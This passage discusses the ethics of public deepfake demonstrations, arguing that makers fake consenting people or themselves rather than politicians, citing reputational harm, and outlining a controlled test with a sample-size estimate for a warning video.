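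A public demonstration seldom needs the face of someone who hasn't agreed. The Obama video was striking because viewers knew the face, but they also know newsreaders, actors and their own teachers, any of whom could volunteer. A presenter could begin a sentence on camera and a deepfake of them could finish it, so that viewers can compare the two. The makers can also fake themselves, as the GZERO journalist did with his voice. Even Ternovski and colleagues, who wanted to study a real politician, decided on ethical grounds not to make a deepfake of Romney and used the old genuine clip instead.

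Another reason to avoid politicians is that a demonstration could damage their reputations. Viewers found the fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma hard to believe but still thought less of the two politicians afterwards. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* adds that the American participants did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot, so the damage fell on Pelosi personally. A deepfake shown as a public warning could do the same to anyone it depicts. Demonstrations that depict dead people avoid this problem but may distress relatives.

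The imaginary team therefore shouldn't release its political clip as a warning, even if the politician agreed to take part in the experiment. It could make a separate video faking one of its own researchers. This would teach people to check sources just as well, and a leak would embarrass only someone who had accepted that risk.

The team should test the video before publishing it, with a comparison group that doesn't see it. Both groups should judge real and fake clips immediately and again some weeks later, including fakes from a generator that the video doesn't cover. The test has to be large enough to detect whether the video makes people call more real clips fake. If each person judged one real clip, the team would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that error from 20% to 25%. Asking each person to judge several real clips would reduce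 that number. If viewers catch more fakes only because they call more of everything fake, the team should change the video or leave it unpublished.
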